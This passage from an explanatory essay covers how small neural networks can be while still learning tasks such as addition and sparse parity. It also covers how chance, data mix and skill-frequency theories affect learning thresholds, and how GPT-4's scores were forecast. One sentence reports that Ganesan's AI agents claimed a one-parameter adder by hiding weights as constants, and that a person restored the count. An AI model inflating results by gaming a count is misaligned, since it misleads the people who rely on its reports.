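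Trained networks have remained larger. The smallest on the board in April had 62 parameters, while *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes one with 57 that also got all 10,010 sums right. On the code page, Zarechnev calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper, but he published the code and the seed so others can check the result.

A network can do addition with 5 hand-set parameters, but the smallest one that training has found so far has 57. Zarechnev put the gap at only 1.43 times, because he compared his 57-parameter trained network with hand-set ones of 36 to 40 parameters. Later hand-set records make it more than eleven times. The version of GPT-3 that first made progress on four- and five-digit sums was about three billion times as large as Zarechnev's network, which trained only on addition.

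Neither record is a fixed property of the task. The trained record is less than a hundredth the size of Claude Code's first attempt. The board's notes mention a "parameter cliff" at about 800 parameters, where several entrants saw accuracy change sharply. Later entrants trained far smaller networks that added perfectly, so the cliff reflected the designs and training methods in use at the time.

Zarechnev got below it partly by building knowledge about addition into the design. His network places the ten digits along an arc of a circle, which takes three numbers in total instead of two learned numbers for each digit. It also uses one block of ten weights for three different purposes. He found many of these savings by looking in larger trained networks for weights that were idle or nearly identical. But he could not plan them all in advance, because some shortcuts that ruined a 170-parameter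 network worked in a 74-parameter one.

The choice of training examples also mattered. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are very rare among random sums. Zarechnev filled 80% of the early training with sums that involved many carries, then gradually reduced the share. All three seeds he tried produced a 74-parameter network that could add, whereas an earlier method had worked for about one seed in ten at 75 parameters.

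People also disagreed about how to count parameters. Ganesan's agents later claimed a one-parameter adder after moving four of the five weights into the program as constants, but Ganesan restored the count to five. AdderBoard leaves out fixed position signals such as the repeating wave, whereas Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, the rules of a similar contest, counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers. The minimum also depends on the architecture. Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, written when transformer adders were still far larger, suggests that a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, could probably add with fewer than ten parameters.

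### From addition to a legal brief

A working adder with five parameters proves that five can be enough, but a smaller one might still exist. Ruling out four would take an argument that covers every possible setting of the weights, like the counting argument for the register. Such an argument can prove that every network below a certain size must fail, given the stated architecture and precision, but it doesn't establish that a larger one will succeed.

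Both kinds of argument require an exact description of the task, such as the rule for addition, which anyone can write down and use to check every answer. Nobody has a rule for turning the documents in a lawsuit into a good legal brief, and many different briefs could be equally good. It is also unclear how much of the work of writing a brief has to happen in sequence. Even if we knew, the depth limit might hardly matter, since a model can write thousands of tokens of notes and drafts before it finishes.

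Storage is the easiest part to estimate. Suppose a lawyer needs to know a million past decisions, each with 1,000 bits of useful content. That makes a billion bits, or 500 million parameters at 2 bits each. A model that can look the decisions up or find them in its prompt needs little of this storage. Even for a model that must memorize them, the minimum is too low to help a developer choose a model size. Llama 3 8B has sixteen times as many parameters, and the calculation does not show whether it could write a competent brief.

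## What training finds, and the part played by chance

A network can be large enough to do a task and still never learn it, because training changes the weights in small steps rather than trying every setting. Each step is guided by the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, averaged over a batch of examples. This method, called gradient descent, can run for a very long time without finding a solution if no small step brings the network noticeably closer to one.

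### A rule hidden in random bits

Sparse parity, the task with hidden positions mentioned earlier, is a simple example. The input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits at k hidden positions, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn the positions from strings paired with correct answers.

Model size is hardly an obstacle to representing a parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a single artificial neuron can represent any parity if its output rises and falls like a sine wave, since it can add up the relevant bits and switch answers each time the total goes up by one. Identifying the right parity also takes very little data. With 50 bits and three hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and each example rules out about half of the remaining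 wrong sets. Checking every set against every example might therefore require only about 15 examples.

Hidden parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the hidden positions are 3, 17 and 41, and a network computes the parity of positions 3, 17 and 42. Its answer is right only when bits 41 and 42 match, which is half the time. It would do equally well with all three positions wrong. Since every set except the correct one scores 50%, a learner that relies on average scores can't do much better than try the sets one by one.

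A known lower bound quantifies this for methods that learn from noisy averages over many examples, as gradient descent usually does. With a fixed amount of noise, these methods need at least on the order of n^k measurements, which for a given k grows at the same rate as the number of possible sets. More precise measurements reduce the number required, but each one requires more examples.

The bound doesn't cover methods that work with individual examples. Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden positions quickly from roughly n examples if none of the answers is wrong. Barak and colleagues note that even gradient descent can avoid the bound if its gradients are accurate enough and the network has a very particular architecture. How hard parity is to learn therefore depends partly on the learning method.

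### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. Once they had chosen a suitable step size, every configuration solved every problem from at least five of 25 random starts. In almost all cases, the error stayed near 50% for most of the run and then fell rapidly. They also proved that an idealised network has an error of at least 49% for almost all the time before it succeeds.

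A blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million training runs did. This suggests that training isn't a blind search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one. Barak and colleagues also restarted training from the same initial weights with different random examples, and the networks succeeded at similar times. Changing the initial weights affected the timing much more.

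They found that the gradient contains a little information about the answer from the start of training. Averaged over all possible strings, its entries for the relevant positions differ slightly in size from the rest. Each update therefore strengthens the relevant weights a little, which explains the gradual growth that Barak later described in his essay on emergence. The largest change in any weight since training began reveals this growth, and it can be measured without knowing the hidden positions.

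The trace gets fainter as k increases. For one simple starting point, Barak and colleagues showed that detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. The table shows this estimate for strings of 50 bits, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Hidden positions | Possible sets | Fewest examples that could identify the set | Examples needed to detect the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 15 | 2,500 |
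| 4 | 230,300 | 18 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 22 | 6,250,000 |
| 6 | 15,890,700 | 24 | 312,500,000 |

Adding three hidden positions to a rule raises the number of examples needed in principle by only nine, but it multiplies the number gradient descent needs by about 125,000. A network large enough to represent either rule might therefore learn the one with fewer hidden positions in minutes and show no sign of the other by the end of its training run.

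Widening the network shortened training on 40-bit strings with three hidden positions, but only up to a point. Networks barely wide enough to represent the answer sometimes failed altogether. Forecasting from small problems was also risky, because training time on longer strings grew faster than the trend on short ones.

### Learning one variable at a time

Parity is an extreme case because none of the hidden bits is any use without the others. Many tasks can be learned in stages, and Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a way to measure how large those stages are. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of several bits becomes their product. Consider two targets that depend on the same four variables, hidden among d inputs:

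staircase: z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4

single product: z1z2z3z4

In the staircase, z1 affects the answer by itself, so gradient descent can find it easily. Once the network uses z1, the term z1z2 makes z2 easy to find, and the remaining variables follow in the same way. With the single product, gradient descent has to find all four variables together.

The leap complexity of a target is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps grows as d^(leap−1), or in proportion to d when the leap is 1, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, and again ignoring constants, that means about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the single product. Networks of similar size can represent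 both targets, so calculating the smallest network that could do each task would not reveal this difference.

Even one intermediate term can greatly reduce the training needed. Learning the product of six variables hidden among 50 takes on the order of 50^5 steps, or 312.5 million. Adding the product of three of those variables to the target lowers the leap from six to three and cuts the number of steps to around 2,500, because gradient descent can find those three variables first and use them to find the other three.

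Abbe and colleagues also trained a network of 300 neurons on a target whose terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, hidden among 100 inputs. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network found each new group of variables.

A version of the conjecture has been proved, but only for two-layer networks, inputs drawn from a bell curve, a particular class of targets and a modified training procedure. The general conjecture allows for some exceptional targets and assumes that only a small, fixed number of inputs matter and that each training step uses a new example. The target must also be written as a formula, so the conjecture can't yet be applied to a task such as writing a legal brief.

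### Changing what a network of fixed size can learn

A trainer can also provide the missing stages by showing the network intermediate results. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) analysed parity when half the bits in the string are relevant. The number of updates the network needs grows exponentially with the length of the string if it sees only final answers, but only as a fixed power of the length if it also sees the intermediate results.

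*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends this result to a one-layer transformer. Kim and Suzuki also point out that the earlier proof of exponential difficulty holds only for certain worst-case errors in the gradient.

Their method breaks parity into pairs. If eight of 16 bits matter, the transformer computes the parity of four pairs, combines those four results into two, and combines those two into the final answer. Each pair takes one step, so there are seven steps in total. At each step, the transformer chooses one pair from at most 231, whereas finding all eight positions at once would mean choosing among 12,870 sets.

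Kim and Suzuki proved that one update is enough if training supplies the correct results of the earlier steps (teacher forcing). Without teacher forcing, the transformer has to build on its own results, including any mistakes. It can still learn in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically if it uses extra data to check its steps.

Training needed only a single update partly because the network was designed for this problem. Kim and Suzuki fixed the part that turns two bits into their parity, so training only had to find which positions to combine. Someone also had to know a suitable sequence of steps in advance. The result still shows that chain of thought can do more than get around the depth limit. Intermediate steps make parity much easier to learn, even though one suitable neuron can compute it without extra layers.

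Adding easier problems to the training data can have a similar effect. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark gave networks strings of 64 bits containing four separate groups of four relevant bits, along with extra control bits that indicated which groups counted. Only one group counted in the easy problems, while all four counted in the hard problem, so its answer was the parity of 16 bits. They built this task by linking the problems in multitask parity, a set of independent parity problems that *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes with a simplified mathematical model.

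None of the 40 networks trained on the hard problem alone had learned it after two billion examples. Another 40 were trained on an equal mixture of the hard problem and the four easy ones. Of these, 27 learned the hard problem within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million, even though only a fifth of their examples were of that problem.

The networks probably learned the parity of each group first and then combined the four results. Finding four relevant bits among 64 means choosing from 635,376 sets, whereas finding all 16 at once means choosing from about 490 trillion. A second hidden layer seems to help with the combining, since only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the hard problem from the mixture, and they took much longer. But this explanation must be incomplete, because the easy problems also helped the networks with one hidden layer, which had no later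 hidden layer in which to combine the results.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks show equally strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text. But their experiment shows that removing easy examples from the data can make a harder skill unlearnable in practice, even when the network and the examples of that skill stay the same. A developer who filters training data to make a specialised model could run into the same problem.

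### The same recipe with different results

Thirteen of the 40 networks trained on the easy problems still failed, although they had the same architecture and data mixture as the 27 that succeeded. Developers rarely see this variation in large models because they usually train only one at each size.

Zhao and colleagues measured it by training 200 networks of each size on the long-addition task described earlier, which tests networks on longer sums than they practised. One-layer networks of any width never managed the longer sums, though they did perfectly on sums of the lengths they had practised. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers and, in a separate series that varied width, at two attention heads per layer. (Each head can focus on its own selection of earlier tokens.) Above these thresholds, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size.

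The most common result switched from failure to success only at a larger size. A small change in the odds can cause this switch. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common result changes from failure to success. Someone who trained one network at each size would probably see a sudden jump and conclude that smaller networks could not learn the task. In a similar experiment on counting, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose chart showed an abrupt jump and another whose chart was close to a straight line.

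Chance can also make larger networks look worse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of increasing size because fewer runs succeeded, even though average accuracy among the successful runs kept rising.

Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, an existing family of models, because training hundreds of large language models from scratch was too expensive. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU exam, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the model with 500 million parameters scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When their share exceeded 20%, all 80 copies scored around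 or above the guessing level. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at a share of only 10%.

A model that scores near zero on a four-option exam is not giving valid answers. Chance therefore mostly affected whether the model learned to answer in the required format, which is closer to showing an ability than to having the knowledge behind it. All 80 copies also shared the same earlier training, so the experiment did not measure how much 80 complete training runs would differ.

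Even so, a forecast of overall loss could be accurate for every copy without predicting which group a copy would join. Zhao and colleagues found that the training loss of the 80 copies formed a single smooth cluster, while their loss on MMLU answers formed two.

In another experiment, they trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network could learn the correct rule, which is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, or a shortcut, which is to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. Both rules work on simple sentences, but they give different results for "My unicorn that doesn't swim can fly". The correct question starts with "can", while the shortcut would produce one starting with "doesn't".

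The training questions fitted both rules, but Zhao and colleagues varied the share of other sentences whose structure favoured the correct one. When that share was 90%, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero. The extra layers made networks apply a rule more consistently, but not always the correct one. Even when all the other sentences favoured the correct rule, some networks learned the shortcut rule instead.

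### Ten seeds at five sizes

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined language models from the Pythia family, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout training, so the researchers could look for when a model first gave the correct next token on a test prompt.

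One prompt contained a sequence followed by the same sequence without its last token, which the model had to supply. With some random seeds, the smaller models never learned to do this. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned it with all ten seeds. Models of the same size learned it at widely different points in training, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

Ten successes out of ten are weaker evidence than they seem, because even if only 74% of all possible seeds succeeded, ten chosen at random would all succeed about one time in twenty. The result also depends on the ability. Even at about the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, it was common for most seeds to fail to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" after a sentence opening that mentions both people.

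The paper traces the sudden improvements to attention. To repeat a sequence, a model needs heads that attend to the previous token and heads that find the token to copy. These heads spread their attention almost evenly before the improvement and focused on the right places afterwards. The researchers inserted attention patterns from just after the improvement into the copy of the model saved just before it, without changing that copy's weights. The patterns of 16 heads were enough to recover most of the improvement, which is good evidence that attention had been limiting the model's performance.

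They then tested the idea on an artificial task made up of many sparse parity problems. Given 16 bits, a transformer had to produce 16 more, each the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. Its loss fell in sudden drops, each when some of its attention heads found the right positions for one output bit. Patterns involving about half the inputs were the hardest to learn. That fits the number of possible subsets, since there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16 but only 560 ways to choose three. With eight relevant bits, the transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right positions, it learned the task in under 1,000.

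Input length also mattered. With 32 bits, transformers almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input bit or on all of them. More attention heads helped with the 16-bit task, but more layers did not, and models with eight or twelve layers could not solve it in 10,000 steps. Extra layers did help on another artificial task, which needed several rounds of processing. Adding parameters can therefore raise or lower the chance of learning a task, depending on where they are added.

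The researchers suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one. This would explain why larger models learn earlier, but it is still a hypothesis. Barak and colleagues found that extra width did not speed up learning the way a parallel search would in networks trained on parity, although most of those networks had no attention heads.

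The Pythia results cover simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. They also rely mostly on a single prompt for each ability, and a model could succeed on different prompts for the same ability at different points in training. It remains an open question whether complicated abilities in much larger models depend as much on chance.

### Forecasting the odds

If training runs that differ only in their random seed can succeed or fail, a forecast of what training will find has to be a probability for a specified training regime. For example, a forecast might be that 70% of training runs with a billion parameters and a stated mixture of data will produce a model that gets at least 90% of ten-digit sums right. Defining a threshold then also requires choosing the share of runs that must succeed.

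The experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. With easy problems in the data, 27 of 40 networks succeeded, which suggests a true success rate between about 52% and 80%. By that estimate, the network is large enough if we require half of all runs to succeed, but too small if we require 90%. Without the easy problems, none of the 40 succeeded, so the true rate is probably below about 7%. A forecast based only on network size could not account for both results.

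Some of this uncertainty might be removable. The starting weights largely determined when the parity networks succeeded, so someone who understood those weights well enough could perhaps forecast an individual run. Language models may be harder to forecast this way. Zhao and colleagues cite research on fine-tuning which found that the order of the data contributed as much to the variation as the starting weights.

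A developer can train a small model several times and keep the best result. If each run has a 30% chance of success, five runs give an 83% chance that at least one will work. Developers can rarely afford to do this with the largest models, and a single run can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. The forecaster would need to make many such forecasts, for different abilities and models, and check whether about 70% of them came true. Abilities that depend on the same attention pattern would tend to appear or fail together, so testing many abilities in one model might provide only a few independent tests.

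## Theories that treat ability as many separate skills

The parity experiments show why one task is harder to learn than another, but a language model learns thousands of things in a single training run. Several theories treat its ability as a large collection of separate skills. They are meant to predict when a network will learn each skill, based on how often the training text uses it and how many parameters it takes up. These theories come closer than any others to predicting a threshold.

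### From skill frequencies to thresholds

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made three assumptions about the skills a network learns, such as recalling a fact or carrying out a procedure like addition. The first is that a network learns each skill completely or not at all. The second is that it learns the most useful skills first, so a larger network can do everything a smaller one can and more. The third is that the k-th most used skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant.

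A scaling law follows from these assumptions. Suppose that each prediction depends on at most one skill, and that lacking it always adds the same amount to the loss. A network with the n most used skills has this added loss only on predictions that need a rarer skill. The share of such predictions is the sum of the frequencies after the n-th, which is roughly proportional to n^−a. If every skill takes up c parameters, a network of N parameters has room for N/c skills. A network thus learns skill k once N reaches ck, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−a, like the parameter term in Hoffmann's formula.

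Data can also limit which skills a network learns. If a network needs t relevant examples to learn a skill, and a fraction f of all examples use that skill, the training set must contain t/f examples. Since f shrinks as k^−(1+a), the data needed grows as k^(1+a), and the remaining loss falls with training set size D as D^−b, where b = a/(1+a). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text does not remove this limit, because extra passes add no new rare skills.

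In a hypothetical case, each skill requires one million parameters and 10,000 relevant examples, and a is 0.34, as in Hoffmann's fit. A model then needs one billion parameters to learn the thousandth skill.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Use of the rarest learned skill | Examples needed to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 17% | 1 in 1,700 | 17 million |
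| 1 billion | 1,000 | 7.9% | 1 in 37,000 | 370 million |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 3.6% | 1 in 810,000 | 8.1 billion |

On a test of the thousandth skill alone, models would go from failing to succeeding at one billion parameters. The total loss would hardly change, because the skill helps with fewer than 0.003% of predictions. Thousands of these drops in loss, each at a different model size, together look like a smooth curve.

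Michaud and colleagues use the same idea to explain why some tasks improve suddenly and others gradually. If a task depends on one skill, or on several that are about equally common, the ability appears all at once. If the task needs skills that vary widely in how common they are, performance improves in many small steps.

The model also predicts how a change in the training text would shift the threshold for a skill, which a curve fitted to test scores cannot do. Suppose ten-digit addition is the thousandth most common skill and a developer puts ten times as many of these sums in the training text. The skill would then rank about 180th, so its threshold would fall from one billion parameters to about 180 million.

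### Testing the assumptions

Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on data built to satisfy its assumptions. They used the multitask parity problem mentioned earlier, with 500 parities that each depended on three of 100 bits. The frequencies of the parities followed a power law with a = 0.4. Networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons learned individual parities suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell as a power law in network size, data and training steps.

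The predicted exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the theory predicted an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45 because networks learned the rarer parities faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

Results from language models are no clearer. For a = 0.34, the theory predicts b = 0.25, which is close to the 0.28 in Hoffmann's fit. But Besiroglu's correction of that fit gives a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, and under the theory b can never be larger than a. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory. Even a good match would not prove that skill frequencies follow a power law, since *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives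 power-law scaling without assuming one.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for separate skills in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, predicting most tokens must draw on several skills. They acknowledge that learning might instead be gradual however finely it is broken down. They also had only one training run at each size, so noise could have caused some of the sharp drops.

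To find the skills automatically, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They calculated the gradient for each token and grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that these predictions used the same part of the network. Many groups made sense to a human reader, such as one in which the model was continuing a sequence of numbers.

If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow the assumed power law. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the slope was about −1.24. The expected slope was −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result supports the theory only weakly. The expected slope came from the Pythia models' own scaling exponent of 0.083, but Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 would imply a slope of −1.34, which fits slightly better. When the researchers tried the method on multitask parity, where they knew the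 true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

### Predicting five skills from one

The quantization model assumes that networks learn skills abruptly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* derives this behaviour for a simplified learner that has every skill built in but barely uses them at first. The strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. As either number grows, the other grows faster, so the strength stays low for a while, rises quickly and then levels off. A skill that appears half as often takes twice as long to learn.

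A real network has to discover each skill first. To account for this, the researchers trained networks on a single parity problem. These networks learned 22 times slower than the simplified learner and needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. The researchers used these three figures to predict how networks would learn five parities with different frequencies.

The experiment used a = 0.6, so the most common parity made up 59% of the examples and the rarest 4.5%. If each parity takes 800 relevant examples to learn, a network should learn the most common one after about 1,350 examples in total and the rarest after about 17,700. Learning all five should take 20 neurons, at four per parity.

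The predictions for training time, data and width were broadly right, but the networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill, and their performance rose more abruptly as the amount of data increased. Results varied widely between networks of the same width, because some used their few neurons to learn a rarer parity instead of a more common one. In a separate test, the times at which a small transformer learned five parities followed the predicted power law.

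This comes close to what a theory of thresholds should do, since it predicts the size needed for particular tasks from measurements on a different task. But the researchers chose the frequencies themselves and made all five parities equally hard. The parities were also independent, whereas in some tasks learning one part makes the next far easier, as the staircase example showed.

### When text combines skills

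Most text requires several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) studied how competence at combinations of skills grows. They assumed that loss follows a scaling law like Hoffmann's instead of trying to analyse training.

The theory focuses on the excess loss, the part above the floor E, which roughly halves when size and data both grow tenfold. In one example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns both groups equal probability when asked who feared violence has an excess loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on that question. Such misunderstandings should become rarer as the excess loss falls.

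Arora and Goyal then imagine that each passage of text uses a few skills drawn at random from a long list. A model is competent at a skill if it correctly answers questions about passages that use that skill, and competent at a combination of skills if it does so for passages that use all of them. A simplified case shows why the two kinds of competence improve together. Suppose every passage uses four skills, and a model fails on a passage only if it lacks at least one of them.

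| Passages failed | Single skills missing | Pairs with a missing skill | Sets of four with a missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 5% |

Halving the number of failed passages roughly halves every other figure in the table. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to handle less regular patterns of failure. They conclude that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

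Models could not have learned most of these combinations by seeing them in training. A list of 10,000 skills has about 416 trillion possible sets of four. A model that could handle a tenth of them would handle over 40 trillion sets, but Chinchilla's training text was only 1.4 trillion tokens long.

The argument depends mainly on what Arora and Goyal call cloze sufficiency, the assumption that a model's average loss on comprehension questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text, perhaps to within a factor of 1.1. They prove that such a link exists for some questions, but admit that those questions are fairly artificial. If the link is weaker for realistic questions, loss on ordinary text could fall without the expected gain in skills.

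The theory also assumes that models generalise. Scaling laws describe loss on held-out text, which according to the theory contains many new combinations of skills, so a falling loss implies that the model can handle them. Arora and Goyal show how much competence this implies, but not how training produces it. Their theory works without a list of skills, so it can't give a threshold for any particular skill.

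### The order in which models learn

If networks learn the most-used skills first, different models should learn them in roughly the same order. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 tasks in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They studied four families of models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

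The rank correlation between two models' orders is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Over 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying text came first, followed by simple changes such as capitalising letters, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that needed knowledge. Difficult reasoning tasks and many of the combined tasks came last.

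Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, were trained on very different text, with much more code in Crystal's. The orders in which they learned the skills still had a correlation of 0.87. This counts slightly against a theory in which frequency alone sets the order, unless the tested skills were about equally common in both collections. The difficulty of the skills, or the way they build on each other, probably matters too.

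Models usually learned a combined task after its parts or at the same time (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases a model learned the combination before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. The average correlation between models fell to about 0.5 when the researchers defined success as reaching a fixed fraction of each model's own best score.

Liu and colleagues then predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change during training without using any of its scores. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered, found other tasks that produced similar activity, and used those tasks' learning curves to estimate the combined task's curve. For different models, the estimates accounted for an average of 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy over training, with a typical error of 7 to 20 percentage points. Using only the curves of simple tasks increased the error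 by about 13 points, which suggests that combining operations adds its own difficulty.

This method can't yet forecast a new ability. The researchers recorded internal activity only on questions that the model answered correctly, so the model already had to be able to do the task. The other learning curves came from the same training run. A developer might be able to use a stable order to predict which ability will come next, but not how much larger the model must be to learn it.

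### Why small models lose rare tasks

In the quantization model, extra parameters only provide room for more skills. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that extra parameters also stop common tasks from overwriting what a network has learned about rare ones.

They began with networks that learned a mixture of 32 simple regression tasks, which involve estimating numbers. Each task has many features, and a feature's utility is how often its task occurs multiplied by how important the feature is within that task. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

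Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data, and the importance of its features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 1%, and its main feature has an importance of 1. Nine features of the common task have higher utility than the rare task's main feature, so a network needs a width of ten to keep anything about the rare task. If the rare task's share rises to 4%, a width of five is enough. The importance of a complicated task is spread over many features, so learning it well takes a wider network even if the task is common.

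A narrow network learns something each time it sees the rare task, but updates for common tasks soon erase it. A wide network has already learned the common tasks so well that they cause only small updates, so its progress on the rare task lasts until the next example. To test this, Huang and colleagues grouped the rare examples into widely spaced batches without changing their overall frequency. Longer gaps hurt learning far more in narrow networks than in wide ones. Training the narrow networks for longer did not help, even though they could have learned any one of the tasks if trained on it alone.

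The researchers then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted two invented tasks. The tasks were comparing two tokens according to a hidden order and adding in a number system that wraps around. The frequency of the task examples ranged from about a thousand in every training batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies and could also solve examples they had not seen in training.

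The comparison task was again harder to learn when the examples were spaced out. Huang and colleagues also checked whether training on ordinary text disturbed the neurons that mattered most for this task. They compared the weight changes caused by ordinary text with the changes that would improve performance on the task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction, the overlap averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, varying widely from batch to batch, and was close to zero in the model with one billion parameters.

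This is better evidence about cause than a fitted curve, because the researchers changed how often a task appeared and found that this changed which models could learn it. They suggest that adding examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model. However, they tested only two very short artificial tasks in language models, and they present their account as one of several complementary explanations for why larger models do better.

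### Skills that nobody can list in advance

To predict when a model will be able to find the fault in a program, a developer would need a list of the skills involved, how often each one appears in the training text, and how many parameters it takes to learn. Nobody can currently provide these, and without them the theory can fit any result. For example, if each skill takes a million parameters and the ability appears at 10 billion, one can always say afterwards that the rarest skill involved must have ranked 10,000th in frequency.

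Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasts would be possible if someone could estimate how often a skill helps predict the training text. That is difficult even for addition, because a search for text like "2534 + 7261 =" would miss invoices, tables of accounts and word problems. Huang and colleagues used invented tasks partly because natural ones appear in so many forms. With their language models, they varied only how frequent the tasks were, because they had no good way to define the complexity of a natural task.

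Inaccurate estimates would lead to large errors. With a = 0.34, underestimating a skill's frequency by a factor of ten would make the predicted threshold 5.6 times too high. If the developer also overestimated the number of parameters needed per skill by a factor of three, the forecast would be 17 billion parameters when the true threshold was one billion.

Researchers can try to discover the skills inside trained networks, for example by grouping gradients. Liu and colleagues object that this works only after training and often finds groups that don't correspond to recognisable skills. The method could still help with prediction if large models learn the same skills as small ones in the same order, but researchers can't use a small model to find skills it has not learned.

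Another reply is to measure how many parameters one skill needs and apply that number to the rest, as researchers did with the five parities. That worked because the parities were equally hard. We have no reason to expect that recalling a capital city and finding a bug in a program need the same number of parameters.

There may be no definite list of skills to find. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units, and they add that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also treat the order of learning as fixed, although it can vary with the random seed.

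The theory is easiest to apply when developers write the training examples themselves, because they know how often the task appears in the training data. They could train small models with different numbers of examples, find the smallest model that learns the task for each number, and use the results to estimate how much of a model's capacity the task takes up. But this works only if some of the small models learn the task.

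## Forecasting a task from smaller models

Developers can forecast a larger model's score on a task without a list of skills. They score small models on the task itself and extend the curve to the larger size. Some of these forecasts have been very accurate, but the longest extrapolations were for tasks that small models could already partly do.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast parts of GPT-4's performance, including its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training text. To forecast this loss, OpenAI fitted the formula aC^b + c, where C is training compute, to similarly trained models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was highly accurate.

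OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and forecast each group's pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that work. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

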